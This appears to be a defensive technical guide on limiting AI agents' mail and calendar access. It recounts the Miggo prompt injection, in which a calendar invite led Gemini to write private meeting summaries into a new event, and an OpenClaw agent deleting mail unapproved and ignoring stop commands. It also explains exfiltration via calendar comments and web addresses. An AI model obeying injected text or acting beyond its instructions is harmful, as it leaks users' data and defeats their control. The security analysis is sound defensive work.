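That announcement, dated 24 November 2026, changed how outside agents are supposed to connect to Workspace. Google made two routes generally available. The first is a set of Google-run MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other products. The second is the Workspace CLI, a command-line program for agents that run on a developer's machine or in an isolated environment. According to Mynavi News, the new features reach all Workspace customers over about two weeks.

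Agents also need their own credentials. An application identifies itself to Google with a client ID, and an agent's developer must now mark this ID as belonging to an AI-powered agent. Google's MCP servers reject requests from user-approved clients that lack the mark. If ordinary software uses the same client, Google tells the developer to create a second one for the agent, which lets the administrator distinguish the agent's access from that of other software, such as a backup program.

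Domain-wide delegation is the most powerful kind of access, but service accounts that have it are exempt from the check because they have no such setting. Google lets administrators control these accounts through delegation settings, so a firm that wants a complete inventory of its agents has to review its delegation list by hand.

From 1 February 2027, Google's terms require agents to use the new routes instead of calling its older REST APIs directly, though ordinary applications can still use those APIs. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) quotes the new clause, which covers any tool that an AI agent drives and also forbids disguising an agent as something else. The quoted sentence mentions only MCP, but Google's announcement offers the CLI as an equal alternative, so a company that relies on the CLI should get Google's confirmation that this satisfies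 the terms.

Reports of the change conflict on two points that matter for read-only access.

Sources conflict on whether the Gmail server can send email. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* lists sending among the operations that require the user's confirmation in the servers and the CLI, which implies that both can send. But Google's tool list for the Gmail server, in a version from before the November release, includes tools for searching, reading, drafting and labelling but none for sending, and the current setup guide still mentions only creating drafts. Smith resolves the contradiction by citing Google's quota page, according to which tools for sending, replying and forwarding exist but "require partner access and aren't generally available". An agent that a company builds itself therefore cannot send through the public server, but a large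 vendor's agent may be able to. Smith notes that Anthropic's Workspace connector for Claude advertises sending, replying and forwarding. A firm that allows the connector cannot assume that Google's server lacks these actions and has to turn them off.

The other is what happens to agents that keep calling the REST APIs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new routes will replace them for agents, and Help Net Security writes of technical enforcement from 1 February, both of which sound like a block. Smith, citing Google's page on usage tiers, reports that such agents keep working but only within the quotas of the free Standard tier, whatever the developer pays for. Gerke, in *Google zieht die Zügel an*, and Playtech's *Google introduce o limită pentru agenții AI care folosesc Gmail și Drive* report the same cap. So direct access breaches the terms, and Google may respond by restricting the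 tool or suspending the account, but the interface does not refuse the call. (The version of the tier page that Google published in May 2026 has no rule about agents yet, and guides based on it are out of date.)

The public Gmail server offers no way to send email, but a token with gmail.compose can still send it through the REST API after 1 February. Doing so would breach Google's terms, but that won't stop someone who has stolen the token.

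The quotas may affect even an agent that is working as intended. According to Gerke, the Standard tier allows each project 5,000 requests a day to the MCP server of each Workspace product. If the example firm ran all 400 briefings through one project, each employee would have 12 Gmail requests a day, far too few to open 60 new messages one by one. Playtech adds that some operations count as several requests. The firm would probably need the paid Scaled tier, where Google will charge for every MCP request to Gmail, Calendar and Drive from 1 April 2027.

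Google said it introduced the tiers partly to prevent unintended large-scale data egress. However, the cap is weak protection against a leak, because an attacker making 5,000 requests a day, at one message per request, could copy a mailbox of 40,000 messages in eight days.

The new terms also cover what a vendor does with mail after reading it, which no scope can control. Help Net Security reports that they forbid vendors from permanently storing raw Workspace data or using it to train models, and require them to delete user data when a customer disconnects the tool. The terms also set a 30-day limit for material derived from Workspace, such as search indexes and user profiles. Smith expects this to hurt assistants that build a long-term memory of an inbox. Customers can't easily check whether a vendor fulfils these contractual duties.

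### What a read-only token prevents

An agent with only gmail.readonly or Mail.Read cannot send, change or delete messages, or create forwarding rules. Forwarding rules are useful to an attacker because they keep copying new mail after the agent has stopped running, and even after the company has revoked its token. Creating one requires gmail.settings.basic in Gmail or MailboxSettings.ReadWrite in Outlook, and a mail agent almost never needs either.

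In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an agent had deleted mail from her inbox. Her experience shows the value of having the service itself refuse such requests. She was using OpenClaw, which Techzine's *Google CLI simplifies Workspace for AI agents* describes as an open-source agent platform that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched in late 2025. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she agreed. By her account, this had worked well on a smaller test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier conversation, and her instruction to wait was lost. When the agent began deleting mail, she told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going and she had to run to her computer to end it.

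The explanation is Yue's own, but it fits how these systems work. Her instruction was text in the model's input, so it had no effect once it was no longer there. No attacker was involved. The successful trial on the test inbox did not reveal the problem because the failure depended on the amount of mail.

Limiting the agent to a list of tools would have helped only if somebody had removed every tool that could delete messages, and some are easy to miss. Google's Gmail server has no tool called "delete", but its labelling tools accept the system label TRASH, so an agent with a gmail.modify token could clear out an inbox by applying that label to its messages. With a read-only token, the first attempt to delete a message would have produced an error. The agent could still have done what Yue asked, because suggesting which messages to delete requires only permission to read them.

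## Stopping the agent from sending invitations and other email

An agent without permission to send mail can still email a stranger if it can create calendar events. It adds the stranger's address to a meeting, and the calendar server sends the invitation. An administrator who blocks outgoing mail therefore also needs to decide what the agent may do with events.

### Why a calendar permission can send mail

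Calendar programs from different companies use three standards to exchange meeting information. iCalendar defines how to write an event as text, including its title, times, attendees and description. iTIP defines the messages that organisers and attendees send each other about the event, such as requests, replies and cancellations. *iCalendar Message-Based Interoperability Protocol (iMIP)* (Melnikov, 2010) defines how to send those messages by email.

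An invitation is an email with an extra part that holds the event and a label that marks it as a request. According to CalConnect, an industry group for calendar standards, the recipient's program typically shows buttons to accept, decline or accept tentatively, and the answer goes back as another email. The event's description can carry a summary of someone's inbox as easily as a normal email can.

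When an agent creates an event in Microsoft 365, the server sends invitations to all the attendees, according to Microsoft. Microsoft lists Calendars.ReadWrite as the only permission the call needs, so an agent can send invitations without Mail.Send. In a Microsoft forum thread, *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, developers ask for a way to turn these emails off, and several complain that years have passed without an answer. One wanted to copy old meetings into Outlook but could not do it without inviting people to events long past.

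Google's *Create events* explains that a new event appears on every attendee's main Google calendar, and that the sendUpdates setting controls whether they also get an email. Text can therefore reach an outsider's calendar without an email.

Replies, updates and cancellations can carry text too. An agent that accepts a meeting through Microsoft Graph can add a comment to the response, and Microsoft again requires only Calendars.ReadWrite. According to Microsoft, an organiser who cancels a meeting can send a comment to all the attendees, but an attendee who tries to cancel gets an error. The agent doesn't specify a recipient in either call. The reply goes to the meeting's organiser, who may be an outsider.

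Some employees can also send invitations on a colleague's behalf. Microsoft's *Create Outlook events in a shared or delegated calendar* shows how a delegate does this by creating an event in the colleague's calendar. If an executive's assistant gives an agent the same access, the agent could send invitations in the executive's name.

### The Gemini case: a leak through a new event

The attack on Gemini that Miggo Security published in January 2026 leaked private data using only the calendar. According to The Hacker News, an attacker sent the target an invitation whose description contained instructions for Gemini. The instructions took effect only when the target asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday.

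To answer, Gemini read the target's events, including the one from the attacker. It then summarised the target's meetings for a particular day, created a new event and wrote the summary into its description. The target saw only a harmless answer, "It's a free time slot" (Security Boulevard, *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats*, 2026). According to Miggo, many companies' calendar settings let the attacker read the summary in the new event.

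After receiving an invitation, the assistant used its access to read and create events, and exposed a summary of private meetings. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw, but data can leak the same way wherever an agent can read private events and write to a calendar that other people can see. The Hacker News also reports that Praetorian, another security company, warned, when discussing a different flaw, that attackers may be able to extract data through any field, log or file a model can write to.

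Conventional application security looks for telltale strings and patterns, as Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, points out in Security Boulevard. The attacker's invitation contained ordinary language, so a filter for suspicious text would have had little to detect. The invitation got past Gemini's existing defences, as Çıtak (2026) reports in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*.

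Blocking outgoing email would not have helped, because Gemini didn't need to send any. Whether another setting would have helped depends on how the attacker saw the event. Either the new event listed the attacker as an attendee, or the attacker could already read the target's calendar, as colleagues often can. Some of the controls below block only one of these routes.

### Mistakes that send calendar mail

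An assistant can send unwanted calendar mail even when no attacker is involved. Koskela (2026), in *How to get Copilot to stop automatically accepting your manager's meetings?*, describes clicking a prompt in Outlook to let Copilot answer invitations. From then on, Copilot accepted his manager's meetings without his approval and before he could intervene.

Koskela found no settings page that listed the automation. He could change it only by asking Copilot, which recognised the request only when he called the feature "email triage". It refused when he used Microsoft's own name, "Copilot calendar instructions". This is one user's experience, and Microsoft may well add a settings page. But it shows that an administrator should check the assistant built into the mail program as well as the agents that connect from outside, since restricting an outside agent's token doesn't affect a built-in feature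 like this one.

Deleting events can also produce a lot of mail. In *Deleting Outlook events sends a lot of emails*, a user of Nylas, the mailbox software vendor, reports that withdrawing a published itinerary made Outlook send a cancellation for every event in it. If an agent told to "clear my calendar for August" deleted 30 meetings with eight guests each, Outlook would send 240 cancellations under the employee's name, and restoring the meetings would mean inviting everyone again.

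### Making the calendar read-only

The strictest control is to give the agent a token that cannot write to the calendar. The calendar service enforces this restriction, and the employee keeps full access because they sign in separately.

According to Google's *Events* reference, an agent can create a Google Calendar event only if its token has at least one of four scopes: calendar, calendar.events, calendar.events.owned or calendar.app.created. An administrator who sees any of these on a consent screen knows that the agent can write to the calendar. In the Miggo case, Gemini's attempt to create an event would have failed without one of these scopes.

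The drawback is that the agent can't book, move, accept or cancel anything, so the example firm's 400 employees together spend roughly 27 hours a week sending invitations by hand.

Read-only calendar access in Outlook may still let an agent send text to any address. According to Microsoft's documentation, an application can forward a meeting to a new recipient with only Calendars.Read, the permission for reading events, and the call accepts a list of recipients and a free-text comment. A second reference page, for Microsoft's PowerShell commands, lists the same permission. This evidence comes only from documentation, so an administrator should try the call with a test account before assuming that it works or fails.

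Forwarding a meeting from a Microsoft 365 mailbox notifies the organiser and adds the new recipient to the organiser's copy of the event. This helps a colleague who organised the meeting spot the forwarding, but it doesn't help if the attacker is the organiser.

The firm can stop the agent from forwarding events in two ways. It can leave forwarding off the agent's tool list, which works as long as the agent cannot run code with access to the token. Or it can grant Calendars.ReadBasic instead, which Microsoft does not list as sufficient for forwarding. The morning briefing would then show times, titles and attendees but no event descriptions. Most employees would hardly miss the descriptions, and the agent would no longer read the field where Miggo's attacker put the instructions.

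### Allowing events without guests

Many useful calendar tasks don't involve other people. An agent can block two hours for the employee to write a report, or reserve a slot until the employee decides whom to invite. An administrator might want to allow only events without guests, but neither Google nor Microsoft offers a general scope for this.

The restriction therefore has to be applied between the model and the calendar. The firm can offer a "create event" tool that has no argument for attendees, or add a policy rule that rejects any call with an attendee in it. Either one affects only the agent, and employees can still add guests themselves. However, the agent can't send legitimate invitations either, so the employee has to open each event and invite people by hand.

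The rule must cover updates as well as new events, because an agent can add guests later. For example, an agent following Google's *recipe-batch-invite-to-event*, a set of instructions for agents that use its command-line program, fetches an existing event, adds a list of attendees and notifies them. An agent can also change the description of a meeting that already has guests, who would see the new text. The check must therefore look up whether the event has guests, because the update call may not include that information.

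For some agents, Google can enforce the restriction itself. According to Google, a service account (an account for software rather than a person) needs domain-wide delegation to add attendees to an event. A firm could give the agent a service account without delegation and share a single calendar with it for tentative bookings. The agent could then write to that calendar, but Google should refuse any attempt to add guests. The firm should confirm this with a test event. If Google does refuse, this restriction is stronger than a rule in the firm's own software.

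In the Miggo case, a ban on guests would have helped only if the attacker was an attendee. An attacker who could read the target's calendar would have seen the summary even in an event without guests. The tool can prevent this by also marking each new event as private, because Google then shows the details only to attendees, not to ordinary readers of the calendar.

### Turning off Google's notifications

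Setting Google's sendUpdates to "all" notifies every guest, "externalOnly" notifies only guests who don't use Google Calendar, and "none" should notify nobody. An administrator could have the tool set it to "none" in every call. Microsoft has no equivalent setting. A reply in the Nylas forum thread *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API* reports that a request to create an Outlook event without notifying participants produces an error.

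The setting is chosen in each call, not fixed for the token or the account. If the model can fill it in, a hostile message can cause it to choose "all". The tool therefore has to fix the value in code, but any other program with the token can still choose a different one. Invitations the employee sends are unaffected.

Google warns that some emails might still go out even when notifications are set to "none". Google Workspace's *Non-Google Calendar users will now always receive update notifications via email* (2018) announced that guests who use another calendar would get an email whenever somebody created, changed or deleted an event, and that the option not to send would apply only to Google Calendar guests. Google's current help page still says this, but the developer reference defines "none" as no notifications. The help page may describe only the calendar's own interface. A firm can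 check by inviting an outside test address that doesn't use Google Calendar, with "none" set.

Stopping the email would do little to prevent a leak, because the event still reaches guests who use Google Calendar. According to Google's *Invite people to your Calendar event*, the only exceptions are guests whose settings keep such events off their calendar. An attacker can set their calendar to accept all events.

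The setting would therefore not have stopped the leak in the Miggo case, and it can also break legitimate invitations. In *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum*, Google warns that "none" can keep events from syncing to external calendars and that some users may lose events altogether, so a client might never learn about a meeting. The setting is not a security control, but it is useful for avoiding a flood of notifications during a large change.

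### Blocking single actions

An administrator can also disable particular actions in the software that runs the agent. In Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building workflows and Copilot Studio agents, a data policy can block individual actions of a connector. The Outlook connector has separate actions for sending an email, creating an event and answering an invitation, so an administrator can block these and still let the agent search and read.

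The platform enforces the policy outside the model. The policy applies to a whole environment, which may contain many workflows and agents, so it can restrict one agent alone only if that agent has its own environment. It does not affect employees who use Outlook directly, but it would stop a workflow in the same environment that emails staff about unpaid expenses.

Blocking "create event" is not enough if the administrator overlooks the connector's general action for sending requests to Microsoft Graph, because the agent can easily use that action to create events too. The administrator should review the connector's current list of actions, block every action that writes or sends, and set the policy to block any actions that Microsoft adds later. The policy doesn't cover agents built outside Power Platform with their own tokens. Within the platform, a complete block would prevent the kind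 of leak Miggo found, because the agent could not create an event.

Other products can apply such rules to one agent at a time. Glean, which sells workplace search and AI agents, lets an administrator limit a rule to particular users, agents and tools (*About agent access policies*). A firm could bar its briefing agent from a calendar tool that its scheduling agent is allowed to use. Glean checks each rule either before a tool runs, when the rule can inspect the arguments, or after the tool returns, when the rule can remove items from the result.

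Glean's rules don't block a call if the rule contains a typo, refers to a field that doesn't exist, or takes too long to check. Glean chose this so that a faulty rule would not interrupt important work. It also recommends running each new rule for 7 to 14 days in a mode that reports violations but doesn't block them. A firm that uses such a rule to stop leaks should test it with a forbidden call before relying on it, and again after every change to the tool.

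### Filtering calendar mail in Exchange

Exchange's mail flow rules can inspect messages after they leave the mailbox, as they pass through the company's server. One condition matches the message type "calendaring". An administrator can combine it with a condition on the recipient to reject all invitations and meeting replies to people outside the company.

Melnikov noted in 2010 that organisations frequently filtered calendar mail at the boundary to keep it within their own systems. Such a filter works better in Exchange than it would on Google. In Microsoft 365, a meeting request arrives as a message, and Outlook then creates the event on the invitee's calendar, according to Microsoft. If the server rejects the message, an outside invitee gets neither the message nor the event.

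But the rule would apply to employees as well as agents, because an agent that works in an employee's mailbox sends from the employee's address, and its invitations look the same to the server. Suppose that 400 of the 1,600 meetings the example firm arranges each week include a client or supplier. Few firms would tolerate a rule that blocked all 400 invitations, including those that employees send themselves, and stopped employees from accepting a client's meeting in the usual way.

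The rule becomes practical if the agent has its own mailbox, because the administrator can then apply it to that address only. The agent would send invitations as "Scheduling assistant" instead of as the employee, so recipients would also know who had written to them.

The rule applies only to calendar messages. It doesn't stop ordinary email or an event written to a calendar that other people can already read. If the Miggo attack had taken place in Exchange, the rule would have stopped an invitation to an outside attacker, but it wouldn't have stopped a colleague from opening the target's calendar and reading the event.

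### Restricting the recipients

The loosest of these controls lets the agent send invitations and other email only to approved recipients, usually addresses at the company's own domain and sometimes a list of known clients. This preserves most of the agent's usefulness, since many meetings involve only colleagues.

A recipient list should name who may receive mail, because an attacker can get around a list of blocked domains by registering a new one in minutes. For agents that have their own mailbox, Nylas's platform can reject messages to domains on a blocked list, and Nylas suggests using this for competitors or test domains. To limit these agents to approved recipients, Nylas recommends a check in the customer's own code, in a function that every outgoing message must pass through.

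Nylas's blocking rule checks every recipient, including blind copies, and rejects the message before it reaches the mail provider. One of Glean's sample rules compares the company's domain only with the "to" field, so an administrator who adapts it has to add the copy fields if the email tool accepts them. Nylas also warns that its blocking rules for outgoing mail apply to the customer's whole application, not to one group of agents, so a rule meant for a test agent would also restrict the other agents.

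Calendar actions are harder to check. An invitation lists its guests, but a call to accept or cancel a meeting contains only a comment and the event's identifier. A rule that checks only the addresses in a call would let an agent accept an attacker's invitation and send the attacker, as organiser, a summary of the inbox in the comment. To prevent this, the rule has to look up the event and check its organiser and guests, or refuse comments altogether.

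An approved recipient can also pass the message on. By default, Google lets guests invite others to an event, so a colleague whom the agent invites could add an outsider, who would then see the description. The tool can turn this setting off for events it creates. Internal mailing lists should also be checked, because some have outside members. An internal-only rule doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account, or against the second version of the Miggo case, in which the attacker could already read the calendar.

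Nylas acknowledges that such a fixed list would block legitimate work, such as an agent's emails to new customers. For that case, it recommends limits on volume and a person's approval before the first message to a new domain. Its sample policy caps an agent at 200 emails a day, and its sample code adds a limit of 50 an hour. These caps limit how many emails an agent stuck in a loop can send, but they do very little to prevent a leak, which may take only one email.

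### What the example firm should set

Neither of the firm's agents needs to send anything, so the firm can keep the read-only and free/busy access it has already chosen. On Microsoft 365, the firm should give the briefing agent Calendars.ReadBasic so that the agent can't forward meetings. Neither agent gets permission to change mailbox settings, so neither can create a forwarding rule.

Suppose the firm later wants the scheduling agent to send invitations. If 1,200 of the 1,600 weekly meetings involve only colleagues, a rule that permits only internal guests would let the agent handle those. Employees would send the other 400 invitations themselves, which would take about 7 hours a week instead of the 27 needed to send all 1,600. At an error rate of 1%, the agent would send 12 wrong invitations a week, but none to a client.

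The firm would have to build that tool carefully, because on both systems a token that can create events can also read them, so the agent could read text written by outsiders. The tool should accept only a time, a title and a list of colleagues, and return only a confirmation. It should leave the description empty and mark the event as private. A misdirected agent could still put a few words in the title, but it would have no access to mail or event details to include there.

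In the table, "blocked" means the control closes the route on its own, and "open" means another control has to close it. A shared event is an event on a calendar that other people can read.

| Control | Email, new or reply | Meeting reply | Invitation | Update or cancellation | Shared event | Forwarding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission to send mail | Blocked | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
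| Calendar read-only | Open | Blocked | Blocked, but Outlook's Calendars.Read may allow forwarding | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Events without guests | Open | Open | Blocked | Blocked if the rule looks up existing guests | Open unless the event is private | Open |
| sendUpdates set to "none" (Google) | Open | Open | Open: the event still arrives | Open: the change still arrives | Open | Open |
| Power Platform policy that blocks every writing or sending action | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
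| Exchange rule against calendar mail to outsiders | Open | Blocked, for employees too | Blocked, for employees too | Blocked, for employees too | Open | Open |
| Internal recipients only | Blocked to outsiders | Blocked if the rule looks up the organiser | Blocked to outsiders | Blocked if the rule looks up the guests | Open | Open |
| No permission to change mailbox settings | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Blocked |
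| The 400-person firm's briefing agent, as set above | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, once a test confirms that Outlook refuses forwarding | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

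## Limiting which messages and events the agent can read

Read-only access prevents the example firm's briefing agent from sending anything, but it does not limit how much the agent can read. The briefing needs only the day's new messages and their threads. Access to the rest of the mailbox does not benefit the firm, and it would let a misdirected agent read years of contracts and salary letters.

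An administrator can limit what the agent reads so that it cannot disclose confidential text, or so that text from outsiders cannot misdirect it. Few limits serve both purposes. For example, excluding old mail protects the secrets in it but does little against attacks, which usually arrive in new mail. Excluding mail from outside senders helps against attacks, but the agent can still read all confidential internal mail.

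### Why a mail scope covers the whole mailbox

None of the Gmail and Outlook permissions described earlier can be limited by date, folder or sender. The narrower ones, such as gmail.metadata and Mail.ReadBasic, hide the body of each message but still cover every message. Abhishek Agrawal, head of the security vendor Material Security, complains in Security Point Break's *The App You Forgot About Is Still Reading Your Email* that no scope limits access to the last six months of email. Approving the same consent screen therefore exposes far more in a chief executive's account with eight years of correspondence than in a new analyst's.

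The services offer two coarse limits. Exchange can confine an application to chosen mailboxes, and a calendar tool can return free/busy times instead of event details. Neither limit relies on classifying individual messages as sensitive, so both avoid classification errors. If the firm excludes 15 mailboxes in the personnel and legal departments, the agent cannot read the 600,000 messages in them, but copies of messages those departments sent to colleagues remain in the colleagues' mailboxes.

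### Filtering before the text reaches the model

A firm that wants to limit access by date, folder or sender has to put software between the mail service and the model. For the briefing, this could be a tool that holds the token and returns only the messages received since the previous working day and the threads they belong to. If each of the day's 60 new messages belongs to a separate thread of five, the model receives 300 messages, less than 1% of the 40,000 in the mailbox.

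The tool's code has to set the time window, so that the model cannot request anything older. Older messages can still get through in threads. If an outsider replies to a two-year-old conversation, the agent can read the whole thread, possibly including internal replies that the outsider never received. The firm could cap the number of older messages per thread, but some summaries would be poorer. Like any limit in a tool, the filter doesn't restrict code that can use the token directly.

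Several vendors sell intermediaries that inspect content instead of dates. These products extend data loss prevention (DLP), a set of rules that detect sensitive content or labels and restrict what people or software may do with it. According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (2026), Bedrock's product works at gateways or inside agent software and can alert the security team, mask the sensitive data or block the action. It also infers what the user wanted and checks the agent's behaviour against that. The inference can be wrong, and the claims about how well it works are Bedrock's own.

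A rival vendor, Bonfy.AI, controls which data agents may draw on and inspects content as it passes through tool calls and MCP servers. Its chief executive, Gidi Cohen, explains in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents are moving sensitive data. Do you know where?* (2026) that it also lets an agent check whether something is safe to share. This check helps prevent honest mistakes, but a misdirected agent may not use it.

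### What Microsoft Purview covers

Data loss prevention (DLP) policies in Purview, Microsoft's data protection service, can restrict what Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat use in their answers. The most established rule uses sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to files and emails. If the administrator selects a label, Copilot doesn't use the content of items that carry it. A company can apply the rule to particular users or groups. Microsoft gives the example of letting only the team working on a merger get summaries of the merger documents.

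The rule covers email sent on or after 1 January 2025, and Microsoft states that the rule doesn't support calendar invitations. A blocked item can still appear among the sources Copilot cites, and its subject line may reveal sensitive information. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The rule also depends on items being labeled, and a client's confidential email won't usually arrive with the firm's label.

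Purview can also detect sensitive content, such as passport or credit card numbers, but for Copilot it checks only the text a user types into the prompt, not the email Copilot reads to answer it. Copilot will therefore summarise an unlabelled email containing a passport number, even though it does not answer a prompt containing the same number. An administrator who sees "sensitive information types" in the policy editor could easily assume that the check covers email too.

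A newer rule excludes email from outside the organisation. Its public preview began in June 2026. In November, Microsoft postponed general release from January to June 2027, according to its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). The rule is off by default. It compares the sender's domain with the organisation's list of domains and doesn't inspect the message, so Copilot can probably still read outside text that a colleague forwards. Microsoft describes the rule only for email, so firms would need to test whether Copilot can still read an outsider's invitation from the calendar.

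Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule on a message from Google about payments. Copilot could no longer find the message, although it was still in the inbox. The rule also applied to mail received before the policy existed, so the same question can produce a different answer once the policy takes effect. If a company runs several linked Microsoft 365 organisations, the rule treats mail between them as external.

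At most firms, a briefing without clients' messages omits much of what employees need to know. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the rule only to likely targets, such as executives, and selecting them through an administrative unit. But Microsoft lists administrative units as unsupported for Copilot policies, so a user group is the safer choice.

These rules cover Copilot and its prebuilt agents. The firm can't rely on them for an agent it builds itself and connects through Microsoft Graph. Microsoft is extending Purview to Cowork, its Copilot agent for longer tasks. In a roadmap entry published on 8 September, Microsoft (2026) planned a preview that month and general release in October. The entry lists three protections: excluding labelled sources, blocking prompts with sensitive content, and keeping such prompts out of web searches. It doesn't mention unlabelled mail with sensitive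 content. An administrator who expects Cowork to start excluding such mail in January 2027 shouldn't connect mailboxes on that assumption until Microsoft has documented the exclusion and a test has confirmed it.

### What Google's DLP for Gemini covers

Google's equivalent, DLP for Gemini, can inspect the mail itself. It scans what the user types and the Workspace data that Gemini finds, and its rules can match labels, words, patterns or predefined types such as social security numbers. A matching rule either blocks Gemini from using the source or only logs the event. If two similar rules conflict, the stricter one applies. In August 2026, Google named only Drive as covered in *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) and promised more services soon. By November, it listed Gmail and Chat as beta features.

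That list doesn't include Calendar, and the rules don't cover Gemini Enterprise or Gemini in Chrome. The feature also requires one of the more expensive subscriptions, such as Enterprise Standard. Google's ordinary DLP rules have similar names but don't limit what an agent reads. According to Google's *Create data protection rules*, they apply when users send email or create or change events.

The table compares the two products for a few typical items. "Open" means that none of the product's rules described here excludes the item.

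| Item | Purview rules for Copilot | Google's DLP for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Email from 2026 labelled "Confidential" | Blocked | Blocked (beta) |
| The same email from 2023 | Open | Blocked (beta); Google gives no cut-off date |
| Unlabelled internal email with a social security number | Open | Blocked (beta) |
| Unlabelled internal email about planned redundancies | Open | Open unless a rule matches its wording |
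| Unlabelled email from an outsider | Blocked (preview) | Open unless a rule matches its content |
| Calendar event with confidential details | Open | Open |

A less selective option is to switch off a whole source. According to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*, administrators can stop Gemini from searching Gmail or Calendar, either for everyone or for one department. Both sources are on by default, and a change can take 48 hours to take effect. Even with Gmail off, Gemini can read an email that the user has open or refers to directly, so a hostile message still reaches the model if an employee opens it and asks about it.

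The switch doesn't control the separate Gemini app. According to Google, a different setting can block the app and its agents from some or all Workspace data. An administrator who wants to keep Gemini out of email needs to use both settings.

### The Copilot fault CW1226324

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that customers had labelled confidential and had configured a DLP policy to exclude. The policy worked for the inbox but not for Sent Items and Drafts. HotHardware's *Microsoft Blames Bug For Copilot Exposing Confidential Emails In Summaries* reports that Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from these two folders.

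Customers first reported the fault on 21 January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026). Microsoft tracked it as CW1226324, began rolling out a fix in early February and contacted some affected customers to check that it worked. The fix was still incomplete in mid-February. CPO Magazine writes that confidential emails from before 20 February may have been affected, and that nobody outside Microsoft knows when the summaries began. Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations were involved.

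ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that, according to Microsoft, Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails the user had written and stored in Drafts and Sent Items in Outlook's desktop version. Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". It conceded that Copilot should have excluded the content, and said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide.

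The first claim is plausible, because Copilot works with the employee's permissions and the employee had written the emails. The National Health Service in England posted a notice about the fault on its IT support site. According to Ada Derana, it likewise told the BBC that the contents of the emails had stayed with their authors and that no patient information was exposed. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot also read incoming messages quoted in sent threads. Microsoft's statement doesn't address whether it did.

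The claim that the policies remained intact is harder to accept, because the policy meant to keep labelled mail out of Copilot's answers failed for weeks in two folders. An employee could have pasted a summary into a document for other people without noticing that it came from a confidential email.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) tested the policy after the fix. Asked about a fictitious "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label. The policy now worked as documented, but the answer still confirmed that the email existed.

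The affected companies had configured everything correctly, so a review of their settings would not have revealed the fault, but a test with a labelled message in each folder would have. The fault did not expose one employee's mail to another because a second control, the user's own permissions, still worked. Those permissions would have helped less against prompt injection, because a misdirected agent uses those same permissions. A mailbox that the company had never connected to Copilot would have been safe from both the fault and prompt injection.

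### Narrowing first or detecting first

Michael Bargury, co-founder and technology chief of the AI security company Zenity, doubts that companies can keep sensitive data out of an agent's reach by narrowing its access. In a Fortune interview quoted by People Matters, he compares the effort to "Whac-a-Mole". He says that agents act for users, work on users' computers and find data that nobody explicitly gave them access to. Companies built their permission systems for people, who are deterred by a little friction, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired". He advises companies to assume that agents will find sensitive data, and to focus on detecting when this happens and reacting quickly.

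The case for narrowing access first is that if agents find whatever is poorly protected, a company should fix the protection before connecting them. Microsoft recommends this for Copilot and offers a weekly check for overshared data on an organisation's 100 most active SharePoint sites. In IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, Gartner analyst Andrew Bales also advises placing restrictions on both people and AI closer to the data.

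IT Brew also reports an October 2026 survey of more than 430 IT professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance and Jazz, a DLP vendor. DLP blocked the data before it left in only 16% of reported detections, and organisations caught just over a third of incidents after the data had gone. The survey covers company data in general, not mailbox agents, but it supports Bargury's doubts about filters and shows that detection often comes too late to prevent the loss.

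Bargury's comparison fits labels and content rules well, because someone has to anticipate every kind of sensitive message, and even a correct rule can fail unnoticed, as happened in CW1226324. It also fits an agent with wide access to an employee's computer. It is much less convincing for a mailbox agent with one token and a few tools. Excluding the legal department's mailboxes doesn't require a list of legal secrets, and a tool that returns only recent threads will leave out a salary letter from 2021 without having to identify it as sensitive.

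The speed of leaks is another reason to narrow what the agent can read. A single email can leak data, and an alert a minute later cannot recall it. Bargury calls for defence in depth, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do first. The example firm should begin with the mailbox limit and the fixed time window, which take little effort and don't depend on judging content. It can then use labels and monitoring for the 300 or so messages per employee that the agent still reads each morning.

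## How a read-only agent can still leak data or mislead its user

The example firm's briefing agent cannot send, change or delete anything, and its filter passes it about 300 messages per employee each morning. Read-only access limits what the agent can do to the mailbox, but not where the text goes once the model has it. The model's answers and its calls to other tools can both carry the contents of a message out of the company.

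### How a web address carries data

When a program requests a web page or an image, it sends the full address to a server, which normally records it. An address can contain almost any text after the site's name. If an attacker gets the model to write a salary figure into an address on the attacker's site, the attacker receives the figure as soon as any program requests that address.

An agent with a tool for opening web pages can leak data by requesting a web address that contains it. The model can also put that address into its answer as an image, which the employee's browser loads automatically, or as a link, which leaks the data when the employee clicks it. None of these methods requires permission to send mail, and the mail service logs only that the agent read some messages. A search in another application can also leak data, because the model chooses the search terms and they go to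 whoever runs that application.

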